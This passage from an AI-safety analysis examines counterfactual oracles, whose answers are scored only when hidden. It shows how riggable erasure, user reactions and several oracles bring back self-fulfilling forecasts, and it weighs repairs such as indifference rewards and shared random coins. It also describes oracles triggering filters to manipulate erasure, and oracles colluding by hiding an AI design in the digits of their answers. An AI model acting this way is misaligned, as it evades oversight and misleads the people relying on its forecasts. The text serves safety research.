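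Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to expect honest forecasts by default. A network could learn to report its best estimate, or to work out which report will maximise its score. Both require the estimate, but the second requires extra calculation that is useless if reports cannot affect anything. Filters and operators that react to answers undermine this argument, because the extra calculation can then raise the score. The incentive to influence erasure is probably weak for a network trained only by supervised learning. It is more concerning in oracles trained by reinforcement learning, and in any capable model that has learned to pursue reward as a goal.

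### Paying the oracle to be indifferent

Designers could try to cancel the incentive by compensating the oracle when people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe several ways to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence the event. They call an event unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change its probability, and riggable if it can.

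The main example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later it earns a reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. Appearances are right two-thirds of the time. Humans check one attendee in a hundred at random and penalise the robot for any mistake they find. The robot's expected reward per attendee is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. The expected penalty from the checks is too small to outweigh the extra reward from serving drinks.

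Giving the robot a corrective reward when it switches jobs solves this. The correction replaces the reward the robot now expects from selling drinks with the reward it would have expected if its original task had continued, so extra wristbands bring it no benefit. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines the corrective reward in general as the difference between the agent's estimates of the two expected values. The post adds that some learning systems don't need this reward, because their estimates do not depend on which policy they are following when an interruption comes. Supervised training on hidden answers is similar, since it does not depend on how an answer came to be hidden.

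Armstrong and O'Rourke also prove a result that covers the counterfactual oracle. If an agent always receives the same reward c when an event Z happens, and its usual reward otherwise, it behaves as if Z were impossible. For the oracle, Z is people reading the answer and c is zero. The proof assumes that Z is unriggable. When it is, c adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy, so any constant would do. When the answer can affect erasure, the expected reward is

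c + P(E | o) × (s(o) − c),

and the value of c matters.

If designers set c equal to the expected score of the honest answer, the expression in brackets is zero for that answer and negative for every other. The honest answer therefore has the highest expected reward however the answer affects erasure, although an answer that is never hidden ties with it. In the example, c should be 100 under the bonus rule and −4 under the penalty rule. Setting c to −4 means a fine of 4 for each answer people read, and the expected reward under the penalty rule is then −4 for answering 10, −4.009 for answering 7 and −4.8 for answering 14.

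Estimating c is difficult under the bonus rule because c is the square of the mean of F, which is what people are asking the oracle for. In the example, honesty stays best only if c is between 80 and 101, so designers would have to estimate the mean to be between about 8.9 and 10.05 before asking. Under the penalty rule, c depends only on the variance, and any estimate of the variance between 3 and 24 is good enough. This is a good reason to prefer the penalty rule when designers suspect that answers might affect erasure.

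A single fine would not work for all questions, because some are much more uncertain than others. The oracle would gain from erasure on the easier questions and from having people read its answers to the harder ones. The estimate also has to match what the oracle expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, designers must calculate the rewards using the agent's model. Suppose people know so little about F that they put its variance at 30, while the oracle correctly puts it at 4. A fine of 30 for each answer people read makes erasure so attractive that the oracle does best to answer 14.

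Asking the oracle for its own estimate creates a new incentive to misreport. If the penalty equals the variance it reports, the oracle can report a variance of 1 and reduce its penalty from 4 to 1 in about 99% of episodes. Designers would need an independent estimate, or a reliable way to read the oracle's expectations from its internal workings.

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty from the outcomes. Suppose two independent outcomes, F₁ and F₂, are available for the same question. Half of the squared difference between them equals the variance on average. Adding this to the penalty rule gives a hidden answer the score

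−(F₁ − o)² + ½(F₁ − F₂)²,

which averages −(o − 10)² in the example. The honest answer has an expected score of zero, so the oracle gains nothing from making its erasure more or less likely, and read answers can keep a reward of zero. The estimate can be very noisy as long as it is right on average. But it requires at least two outcomes from the same conditions, which suits a factory's daily output better than a company's share price on one particular date.

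Boeken and colleagues also discuss a method from earlier research that divides each score by the probability of the case in which it arises. For an oracle, this means dividing the score of a hidden answer by P(E | o). The division cancels the probability of erasure in the expected reward, leaving only the expected score, which is highest for the honest answer under either rule. Designers then need to know how likely every possible answer is to be hidden, and no probability can be zero. If they believe that the answer 14 has a 4% chance of erasure when the true figure is 5%, its expected reward under the bonus rule is 105, against 100 for honesty. The penalty rule tolerates larger errors here, since the answer 7 becomes the better choice only if its true chance of erasure is less than about a third of the estimate. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is an unbiased way to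 estimate these weights.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest replacing a riggable event with an unriggable one, defined by what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. The concert robot's drinks reward could depend on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. An oracle's reward could depend on whether operators would have hidden a standard reply, such as a blank page. The oracle cannot influence that, but operators will sometimes release the actual answer when they would have hidden the blank page. The system would then score an answer that people have read, and the oracle would again have a reason to make self-fulfilling predictions.

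Any estimate of how operators and filters respond can also become outdated. A commenter on a post by Armstrong about indifference among several agents warned that agents who join a system later could break the indifference of those already in it, and noted that the compensatory rewards depend on predicting how the other agents reason. A content filter that keeps learning poses this problem, because each update can change which answers it blocks, and rewards based on the old version would then be wrong.

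## What people do after an answer is hidden

The oracle's forecast can mislead its users even if the only thing that hides answers is a coin flip that nobody can foresee or influence. The coin flip makes hidden episodes a fair sample of all episodes up to the moment the answer is erased. After that, someone who asked a question and got a blank screen may behave differently from someone who never asked.

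### Reactions to a blank screen

Suppose a company asks the oracle how many units a new product will sell in its first month. If managers launched it on schedule without a forecast, it would sell 1,000. But managers who expected a forecast and got none postpone the launch 40% of the time, which makes that month's sales zero. Episodes with hidden answers therefore average 600 sales, so the oracle answers 600. People read that number in 99 out of 100 episodes and may cancel a product that was worth launching.

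In general, if people react to a blank in a share s of hidden episodes, and their reaction changes the outcome by D on average, the forecast shifts by sD, regardless of the coin's rate. Designers can dilute the bias from emergencies by hiding more answers at random, but this doesn't reduce the bias from people's reactions, because each additional hidden episode has the same 40% chance of a postponed launch.

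When an answer is hidden, some users might fall back on an older forecasting method, hire a consultant or wait a week. Some might also draw conclusions from the fact that it was hidden. An investor may sell if she suspects the oracle's owners of withholding bad news, though she would learn nothing from the missing answer if she knew that a coin flip had decided whether to hide it.

The condition "if nobody read the answer" therefore leaves open what people do instead, and designers can settle this in advance. In *Contest*, Armstrong considers funders who want to choose among a million AI safety projects. They commit to picking two teams at random if they do not see the oracle's answer, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the other. Without the commitment, there would be no comparison to score the answer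 against. One entrant proposed that people commit to writing, a week after any erasure, the most useful message they could have sent to their past selves. The oracle must predict that message. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that only explains and predicts, similarly allows questions that assume either that the output is deleted or that people take some specified precaution.

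The oracle predicts what people will do, whatever they have promised. If it predicts a one-in-five chance that the funders will abandon their plan, its answer will reflect that. Armstrong (2017) mentions another difficulty, for users who supply the score themselves, in a footnote to *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. After an erasure, they would have to enter their figures dispassionately, without knowing what the oracle had predicted.

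### Asking again

Many people who got a blank would ask again. Armstrong says they must not do this until the question has resolved and the oracle has received its final reward. His reason is that what they do after an erasure determines the answers they get when nothing is erased. Once they have read an answer, that oracle's episode is over and they can consult another oracle immediately.

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrate the danger using two oracles with separate erasure events, E1 and E2. If the first answer stays hidden, the user asks the second oracle the same question. The first oracle earns a reward only when E1 happens, so it reports E[F | E1]. But people then nearly always read the second oracle's answer, and the user wanted E[F | E1, E2], the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer.

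The gap can be large. Suppose the price of a computer chip will be 100 if nobody reads a forecast. If people read a forecast of p, buyers stockpile and the price becomes 60 + 0.6p. A forecast of 100 then leads to a price of 120, and a forecast of 150 makes itself true. Each oracle has its own 1% coin, and the user gives up after two blanks. The second oracle is scored only when both answers stay hidden, so it answers 100. The first expects people to read that 100 in 99% of its hidden episodes, so it answers

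0.99 × 120 + 0.01 × 100 = 119.8.

A third oracle in reserve would raise the first one's answer to 131.8, and a fourth would raise it to 139.0. As more backups are added, the answer approaches 150. The same thing happens if the user keeps asking a single oracle that always gives the same answer. Somebody eventually reads every answer the coin has hidden, so 150 is the only forecast that can be right on average in hidden episodes.

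A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced Armstrong's work, suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would go unread too, so that users could ask again freely. Armstrong replied that n erasures in a row have probability εⁿ and would probably make the user behave in a very frustrated way, and that this behaviour would then determine all the oracle's answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the probability of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion. He preferred to reduce ε and keep the ban on asking again.

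A lower ε makes the ban easier to tolerate, since users lose fewer answers. But if users break the ban anyway, it barely changes the forecast. The first oracle conditions on its own erasure however rare that is, and its answer rises slightly as ε falls, from 119.8 towards 120. With a lower ε, emergencies and faults also account for a larger share of the hidden episodes, so it seems a poor remedy unless designers have already ruled those out.

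### Questions that give away other answers

Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to ask the same thing repeatedly, perhaps rephrased or split into parts. Software could block exact repeats, but different questions can have closely connected answers. If the coin hides the forecast for June, and people read forecasts of 118 for May and 122 for July, they can guess that the June forecast was about 120. The June forecast is then scored against an outcome from a world it has influenced, which pushes training back towards self-fulfilling forecasts.

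A partial leak moves the answer part of the way. If neighbouring forecasts reveal the hidden chip price in half of the hidden episodes, the trained answer must satisfy p = 0.5(60 + 0.6p) + 0.5 × 100, which makes it about 114.

One erasure event can cover a whole batch of related questions, which prevents leaks between them. But it is hard to decide where the batch should end, because a forecast of chip prices also gives information about phone sales and chip makers' share prices. Some uses of an oracle also depend on related answers staying available. Under one proposal in *Contest*, a person answers the question after an erasure with the oracle's help on subquestions, and software scores the oracle by comparing its hidden answer with the person's. If the erasure also covered the subquestions, the person would have to answer them all alone. With ten subquestions to each question and three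 levels of them, that would be 1,110 extra questions.

### Several oracles with separate coins

Separate oracles can bring back self-fulfilling answers even if nobody asks twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other company's. If one oracle would forecast 100, the other should forecast about 120, the first should then forecast about 132, and so on until the two forecasts are consistent with each other.

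In the chip example, suppose buyers respond to the average of whatever forecasts they can see. With separate 1% coins, both oracles settle on the value that solves

p = 0.99(60 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 100,

which is 148.8. When people read both forecasts, the price comes out at 149.3. Each company sees its forecasts come true to within about 0.5 and could reasonably conclude that its oracle has no effect on the market, although the two forecasts together have raised the price by almost half.

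Each oracle is right about what happens when its own answer goes unread, and each, taken alone, meets all four conditions for independent erasure. Neither is trying to influence anyone. But the companies wanted to know what happens when nobody reads any forecast, and neither oracle's reward depends on that.

Adding oracles makes this worse. With three oracles and a separate 1% coin for each, the chance that the other two answers are hidden when one oracle's answer is hidden is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so all three answer 149.99. If they shared one coin, the chance would be 1, and all three would answer 100.

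When an outcome has several self-fulfilling values, the starting point can determine which one the oracles reach. Heitzig, who proposes that oracles report sets of values rather than single values, gives a reaction curve for the startup example. The startup's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. Applying the curve repeatedly from there gives 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and so on towards 0.1. A single oracle would answer 0.4. In a chain of six oracles, where each predicts what happens if people read the next one's answer, the first would answer about 0.12. If the chance with no answer had been just above 0.8, the same process would have climbed to 0.9. The startup's chance of success could therefore depend on how many companies sell forecasts, even if no oracle prefers one outcome to another.

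Research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, suggests that ordinary training can reach such points. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several learners whose models jointly affect the data. The models are "performatively stable" when each is the best fit to the data that all of them together produce. Under mild assumptions, the learners reach stability by repeatedly retraining on new data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to no-regret learners, whose average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If every learner is of this kind, the mixture of models they have used over time is stable. One of the paper's examples is commute times, which depend on the routes that several navigation apps recommend.

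These theorems concern systems trained on all outcomes, while counterfactual oracles learn only from episodes in which their answers are hidden. The difference is small when there are many oracles. Rubi and Johannes point out that losing one oracle hardly affects a large collection, so the episodes in which an oracle's answer is hidden look much like those in which it is read.

In the same line of research, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that under the usual assumptions of smoothness and convexity there is exactly one stable point. This would leave the oracles nothing to select, which removes one worry about hidden goals. The chip market is a simple case, because each extra unit in the forecast adds only 0.6 to the price. The startup has several self-fulfilling values because its reaction is steeper in places. Near 0.8, raising the forecast by 0.01 raises the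 chance of success by almost 0.012. Even a unique stable point can be far from the unread outcome, as 150 is from 100.

### One coin for all of them

Erasure should therefore be independent of events in the world but shared among oracles whose answers affect the same outcome. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* made a similar point about oracles built separately. Unless their builders agree to use the same random numbers, each oracle trains on episodes in which the others' forecasts are still public.

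Sharing the coin also produces episodes in which all the answers are hidden, which would almost never happen with separate coins. Three separate 1% coins would hide all three answers about once in a million episodes. Designers could keep separate coins and ask each oracle to assume that all the answers were hidden, but the oracle would have almost no experience of such episodes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that when an assumed scenario is flatly inconsistent with the training data, any probability may appear valid.

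A shared blackout, in which all oracles go silent together, requires rivals to cooperate, and they must first agree on what counts as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes see no clean definition, since many existing systems make predictions and people can start an asset bubble without any machine. They would prefer oracles to predict a world where oracles cannot exist, but they do not know how to train for that. A shared blackout comes closer to that world than hiding a single answer does, at least for short forecasts. A commenter on their post observed that if only one oracle goes silent, people will build another. They would have little time to do that during a week-long shared blackout, but they probably would if the question took five years to resolve.

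A blackout also has to last until the question resolves, or a forecast made the next day will reach people in time to affect the outcome. Commenters on *Contest* suggested that whenever the coin hides a forecast for N days ahead, people should stop using oracles for N days, and "erasure insurance" would compensate customers. They wanted to stop a future hostile AI from passing messages back through a chain of overlapping forecasts, but the rule would also keep later forecasts out of hidden episodes. Under this rule, a company that asks one question a day about prices 30 days ahead would have no forecasts for nearly a quarter of the time if the coin hid 1% of answers, and for about 3% of the time if it hid 0.1%.

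The oracles also learn more slowly. Over 1,000 days, a shared daily coin with a 1% rate produces about ten blackout days, however many questions people ask. If one of the ten falls in a financial crisis, the crisis gets about a tenth of the weight in everything the oracles learn from that period. A separate coin for each question would have spread the hidden answers over far more days.

The timing of the draw matters too. Suppose one draw covers a whole day and an oracle that answers in the afternoon can find out whether people read the morning's forecasts. On most days it then knows that people will read its own answer, so it gets no reward for accuracy. To prevent this, every oracle the draw covers would have to commit to its answer before anyone learned the result.

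*hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that two oracles could cooperate without communicating, each reasoning that the other will think as it does. Each would use the last digits of its answer to hide a design for an AI that rewards the other oracle. A commenter adds that a single global erasure event does not prevent this if an oracle suspects that the event doesn't cover every oracle.

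Another commenter there described a version without bargaining. One oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Both produce numbers that encode the same hostile AI. People then build the AI, and it manipulates markets and harvests until both forecasts are correct. The example shows that such a loop could be consistent, but ordinary forecasts can be consistent too, so it gives little reason to think that two oracles would arrive at the loop. It does suggest that oracles answering different questions may also need to share a coin.

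Finally, a joint blackout of forecasts is unusual, and traders who lose every forecast on the same morning may suspect a cyberattack or a government hiding bad news. Suppose chip buyers respond by stockpiling, which raises the price from 100 to 115. Every oracle on the shared coin will then answer 115. That is still much closer to the unread outcome than the 149.99 that separate coins produce, but a panic that raised the price by more than 50 would make the shared coin the worse choice. More frequent blackouts would probably cause less alarm, because people would be used to them, but users would lose more answers. A notice that the coin caused the blackout might also calm people, if they believed it.

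## Evidence from systems that withhold predictions by design or by accident

No published experiment, including Armstrong and O'Rourke's test with 26 companies, appears to have made the erasure of an oracle's answers depend on events in the world and measured the result. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals and payment companies that deliberately take no action in some cases, and from outages that cut people off from an AI system or from medical records. Nearly all of it is about how withholding affects the data. Only the evidence from decision markets, which pay people for forecasts, involves forecasters who think about how they will be scored.

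### Patients without a risk score

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to fall ill. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, and some of them stay well as a result. If developers then retrain the score on those patients, it will underestimate the risk for similar people. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give the example of QRISK3, which predicts heart disease and strokes over ten years and can lead a doctor to prescribe statins. Doctors want to know the risk under ordinary care without a score, which corresponds to the outcome when nobody reads an oracle's prediction.

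*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving no score to a randomly chosen group of patients, the hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score did not exist, and developers retrain the score only on data from these patients. This is the counterfactual oracle's design with patients in place of questions, except that there is no reward.

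The group that goes without scores must be large enough to train a good score for everyone else, but enlarging it leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Because they did not have the original patient data, they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training cases. Their estimate was 10,271, or about 2.6% of the pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A method that assumes less about the rate of improvement gave 13,313. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years was almost the same, 8,172 for the smaller group and 8,164 for the larger, so the exact size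 matters little. They advise erring on the large side, because outcomes can worsen faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a well-chosen hold-out set makes the total harm from missing and inaccurate scores grow more slowly than the population. If developers never update the score, or retrain it on everybody, that harm grows at least as fast as the population.

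One of their results bears on how rare erasure should be. If a score's squared error halves whenever the training data doubles, the best hold-out size grows only with the square root of the population. A population 100 times larger needs a hold-out group only ten times larger, so the held-out share falls from 2.6% to 0.26%. The smaller share is efficient if chance alone picks the group. But if computer failures also hide the scores of 0.1% of patients, all in overwhelmed clinics, those patients make up about 4% of everyone without a score when the deliberate share is 2.6%, and 28% when it is 0.26%. The calculation of the best size leaves out this effect, which the covariance formula predicts.

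### When doctors or patients choose

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that retraining on patients who received a score but no treatment is not a good enough substitute for withholding scores. A likely reason is that doctors know things about their patients that are not in the records. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain record are frail and have a 10% risk, while the others have a 2% risk, so the average is 6%. If doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and none of the others, the untreated group contains one frail patient for every five others, and its average risk is 3.3%. A score trained on this group would be little more than half of the true average risk.

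If doctors accepted the hold-out set in principle but insisted on seeing the scores of 80% of their frail patients, they would bias it in the same way as operators who override the coin flip when they are worried.

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to form the group: drawing individual patients at random, drawing whole hospitals or regions at random, and asking for volunteers. They consider individual draws the best statistically. Volunteers probably differ from other patients, and although developers can balance the group by known characteristics, they cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Drawing whole hospitals ensures that neighbouring patients get the same care, but a few unusual hospitals can distort the sample.

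Separate hospitals also help with a leak that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe. Doctors who have used a score for long enough may learn what it responds to and apply those lessons to patients who have no score. The researchers do not think this is serious if the lessons last, because ordinary care has then changed permanently. An oracle's users could learn from its past answers in the same way. Its forecast would then describe a world in which people have not read the current answer but still apply what they learned from earlier ones.

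Some predictions are too important to withhold. Chislett and colleagues contrast a Scottish score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year with the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Family doctors without the Scottish score can still use their own judgement, and any harm is likely to be small and slow. Withholding sepsis alerts could kill people, and they consider it unethical even if patients consent. They add that an inaccurate score also does the most harm in such settings. For an oracle, positivity is therefore most likely to fail on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

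Hold-out sets provide good evidence about conditions 1 and 4, because problems with a sample of patients don't depend on what kind of system learns from it. They provide little evidence about incentives, because a risk score is a formula fitted to data and gains nothing from being accurate only for the patients in the hold-out set.

### Letting suspected fraud through

A company that blocks a suspicious payment never finds out whether it was fraudulent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how this affected the payments company Stripe. A model that gave each payment a fraud score did well at first, but a new model built the same way a year later from newer data did much worse. The main problem was that the first model had changed the data by blocking payments, though fraudsters had also adapted a little.

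Stripe's first remedy was to block payments that scored above 50 but let a random 5% of them through. Manapat uses invented figures to show how this lets the company estimate the share of fraud its model catches. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company lets 5,000 of those through. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, each stands for 20, so the full 100,000 probably include 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

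Releasing a uniform 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Manapat recommends making the chance of release depend on the score. The system might let through many payments that score 51 and only one in 10,000 of those that score 100. For each payment, it compares a random number with the chance for that score and records both the chance and the decision. Analysts then weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) also suggests favouring the release of payments that would cost little if fraudulent or for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

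Stripe's estimates of its own accuracy jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left the 90-day period under review.

Repeated attempts also cause trouble, because a fraudster whose card is declined may try again, just as an oracle's user may ask again after an erasure. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. Manapat solves this by making a single draw for the whole checkout session.

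In this scheme the model's output affects its own chance of being checked, so condition 3 fails by design. A model could reduce that chance by giving every doubtful payment a score of 100. The weights remove the incentive to do this on average, but only if the recorded chances are correct. Stripe's models learned from labelled payments and had no incentive to avoid checks, so Stripe's experience is not evidence of whether a reward-seeking system would exploit an error in the weights.

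Insurers typically investigate the claims that look most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that this can lead them to learn the wrong signs of fraud. If a model wrongly rates a certain type of claim as low-risk, nobody investigates those claims and the error goes uncorrected. The paper proposes picking claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. It also explains that solid evidence is scarce because comparing selection methods on real data would require a sample of claims chosen at random and then investigated.

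Accuracy figures may not show the damage, just as they may not for an oracle scored on unrepresentative episodes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a fraud-detection system whose operators never learn the truth about the cases it flags. The false-alarm rate they would calculate from their own records differs from the rate based on the true labels.

### When ChatGPT goes down

An outage withholds an AI system's answers from everyone at once. Economists have used outages as natural experiments, which are events that separate people into groups much as a researcher would. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading*, found that US stock trading fell while ChatGPT was unavailable. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article by Chong from their university, reports that they studied eight outages during trading hours between February and August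 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. It also reports that trading volume fell by about 10%, with the marked decline coming about half an hour after an outage began.

Cheng and colleagues argue that regular market patterns cannot explain the fall in trading, since the outages came on different days and at different times. They also searched the news to make sure that no other services had failed at the same time. These checks do not exclude a common cause, such as a major news event that overloads ChatGPT and also moves the market. But such an event would probably increase trading and so hide part of the decline.

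*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) tests this more directly and finds that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during outages. The result held when the paper excluded days with company news and days with inflation figures or US central bank meetings, and a placebo test found no significant effect. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) also treats outages as shocks from outside the market, to estimate how much hedge funds gain from using AI.

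It is easier to argue that a government order is unrelated to the outcome, because its cause is public. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and the ban lasted four weeks. Italian developers did not choose to lose access, and the order had nothing to do with the state of their projects. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares how the work of software developers changed in Italy with how it changed in France or Portugal over the same period, so events that affected all three countries cancel out.

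The causes of ordinary outages are mostly unknown. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 technology providers, including 709 disruptions of one to 24 hours that affected software developers' use of AI models. When companies gave a cause, 27% of cases came from a cloud provider, 20% from new releases or changed settings, 19% from overload, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. Overload is the most worrying of these for an oracle, because people may ask the most questions in a crisis. But 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause, so anyone who wanted to discard suspicious outages could rarely identify them.

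Wu used the registry to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 0.67 of its usual level, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.92. Programs already in use kept trading as before. Wu ran several checks that designers could copy for erasures:

- Allowing for simultaneous failures at cloud providers left the estimate almost unchanged, at 0.66.
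- Releases showed no consistent change in the six hours before an outage.
- The same accounts continued to release other kinds of program at close to the normal rate.

Another of Wu's results was less clear. When the value of a borrower's collateral falls too far, trading programs can repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount, which is called a liquidation. In Wu's main sample, liquidations during outages ran at about a quarter of the rate at the same hours on nearby days. In a larger sample, they ran at about half the rate, with a confidence interval that included no change. The timing did not fit the idea that outages stop the programs, because in one comparison that followed the same outages throughout, liquidations were already low in two of the three periods before the outage began. Yet they seemed lower during outages than at the same time one day earlier, though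 that difference could be chance. Wu does not explain the shortfall. Liquidations come in bursts, so the outages may have fallen outside the busy periods, or they may have overlapped with other failures that nobody recorded.

If an oracle forecast liquidations and only outages like these hid its answers, it would predict about a quarter of the normal number. If the outages prevented liquidations, condition 4 would have failed. If outages tended to come when markets were calm, condition 1 would have failed. If the pattern was luck, more outages would eventually correct it. Wu could not tell these explanations apart even with more than 150 outages and a precise record of every trade, so operators with a handful of accidental erasures are unlikely to do better.

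### When hospital records go down

When an electronic record system fails, doctors lose more than predictions. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, reports that surgical patients exposed to such a failure spent 1.10 times as long in the operating room as unexposed patients and stayed in hospital 1.04 times as long afterwards. If the failure caused the longer stays, an oracle that ran on the same computers and was scored only during failures would overestimate a five-day stay by about five hours.

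Failures can also change how staff measure the outcome. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that workload rose substantially, while the effect on crowding varied. Staff had recorded their data on paper or in a backup spreadsheet and copied it into the main system later. The paper warns that the different recording methods, or copying mistakes, could account for some of the differences. It adds that unmeasured factors may have contributed and that an observational study could not establish the cause. Armstrong stresses that the answers people read can only be as good as the scoring of the answers they do not read. When the erasure is accidental, that scoring may depend on notes that overworked staff wrote by hand.

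### Paying for forecasts of policies that may never happen

In a decision market, traders forecast what would happen under each of several options, and someone uses the forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the most obvious rule, always choosing the option with the best forecast. This rule can reward dishonest forecasts because nobody observes how the rejected options would have turned out.

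Suppose a city will adopt whichever of two policies the market rates more likely to succeed. The market gives policy A a 60% chance and policy B a 70% chance. A trader agrees about A but knows B's chance is only 50%. The market pays traders for reducing the squared error of its forecast. If the trader lowers B to 50%, the city adopts A, nobody tests the forecast for B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader lowers B only to 61%, the city adopts B, and the trader expects to earn 0.028. The trader therefore expects to earn more by letting the city adopt the worse policy.

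*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states a result that Chen and colleagues proved in 2011: a decision market is strictly proper if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. In the example, the city could adopt the lower-rated policy 1% of the time, and the market could divide each payment by the chance that the city would adopt the policy it concerns. An honest forecast of 50% for B would then earn 0.04 on average, while a forecast of 61% would still earn only 0.028.

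The drawback is that the city must sometimes adopt a policy it expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making this very unlikely causes payments to vary greatly and exposes whoever runs the market to large losses. In the example, the honest trader usually earns nothing from B, but one time in a hundred either wins 24 or loses 16. The paper suggests asking traders about a proxy instead, so that the decision maker can always choose the best option.

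This result applies to an oracle more directly than the evidence from hospitals or outages, because it holds for any forecaster that maximises its expected score. A counterfactual oracle needs less randomness than a decision market, since people want its forecast only for the case where the answer goes unread. If the chance of erasure is above zero and the same for every answer, the score does not have to be divided by that chance. Operators who withhold frightening flood forecasts give the oracle the same opportunity as the trader.

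*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a way to keep forecasters honest without a random decision. Several people report at the same time, without knowing what the others have said. A fixed rule turns the reports into a final choice, but each person is unsure what that choice will be, and under certain technical conditions this uncertainty can replace a random draw. A fixed rule could similarly decide which of an oracle's answers to hide, as long as the oracle could not work out the result and the rule had no connection with the outcome. An oracle that learned to predict the other inputs to the rule would again have the trader's opportunity to gain by reporting dishonestly.

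## Making erasure random again, or doing without it

Designers who suspect that faults or habits hide some answers can try to restore a fair sample of hidden episodes, or they can switch to an oracle that never needs its answers hidden. The factory example is a convenient test of the repairs. Output is 100 in a normal week and 40 in an emergency, and emergencies occur in one episode in a thousand and always hide the answer. The correct forecast is 99.94, but with a coin rate of 0.01 the unrepaired oracle forecasts 94.5.

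### Paying only for the coin's erasures

Armstrong and O'Rourke multiply the score by I_E, which is 1 whenever the answer stays hidden. The simplest repair replaces it with I_C, which is 1 only when the coin selects the answer for hiding:

R = I_C · S(F, o).

The oracle now gets no reward for an answer hidden by a power cut unless the coin also selected it. In a million episodes with ε at 0.01, the coin selects about 9,990 normal weeks and 10 emergencies, and their average output is 99.94. The forecast is the same at any coin rate, because the coin selects the same fraction of emergencies as of normal weeks.

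The change also removes the oracle's reason to influence erasure. If an oracle adds an invented home address to trigger a content filter, the filter still hides the answer, but the coin selects one answer in a hundred regardless of content. Designers also don't have to estimate the compensating rewards that indifference methods need.

However, the system must flip the coin in every episode, even when a fault has already hidden the answer, and it must reward the oracle for every answer the coin selects, even if a fault would have hidden it anyway. Suppose the log allows only one cause per erasure, and staff enter "power cut" for the ten emergencies that the coin also selected. If designers discard every erasure with a fault in the log, they discard all the emergencies, and the oracle answers 100.

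The repair also fails if nobody can measure the outcome. When emergencies always stop the scoring, the oracle answers 100 and gives emergencies a probability of zero, just as it would without the repair. When only half of emergencies stop the scoring, the oracle answers 99.97, which is much better than the 97.1 it gives without the repair, but it still puts the chance of an emergency at half its true value. Storing the sealed answer at another site and looking up the output once the power returns would recover many of these cases. If some outcomes are permanently lost, designers can still set limits on the average. For example, if 0.1% of the selected outcomes are missing, the rest are all 100, and output always lies between 0 and 100, the average must be between 99.9 and 100.

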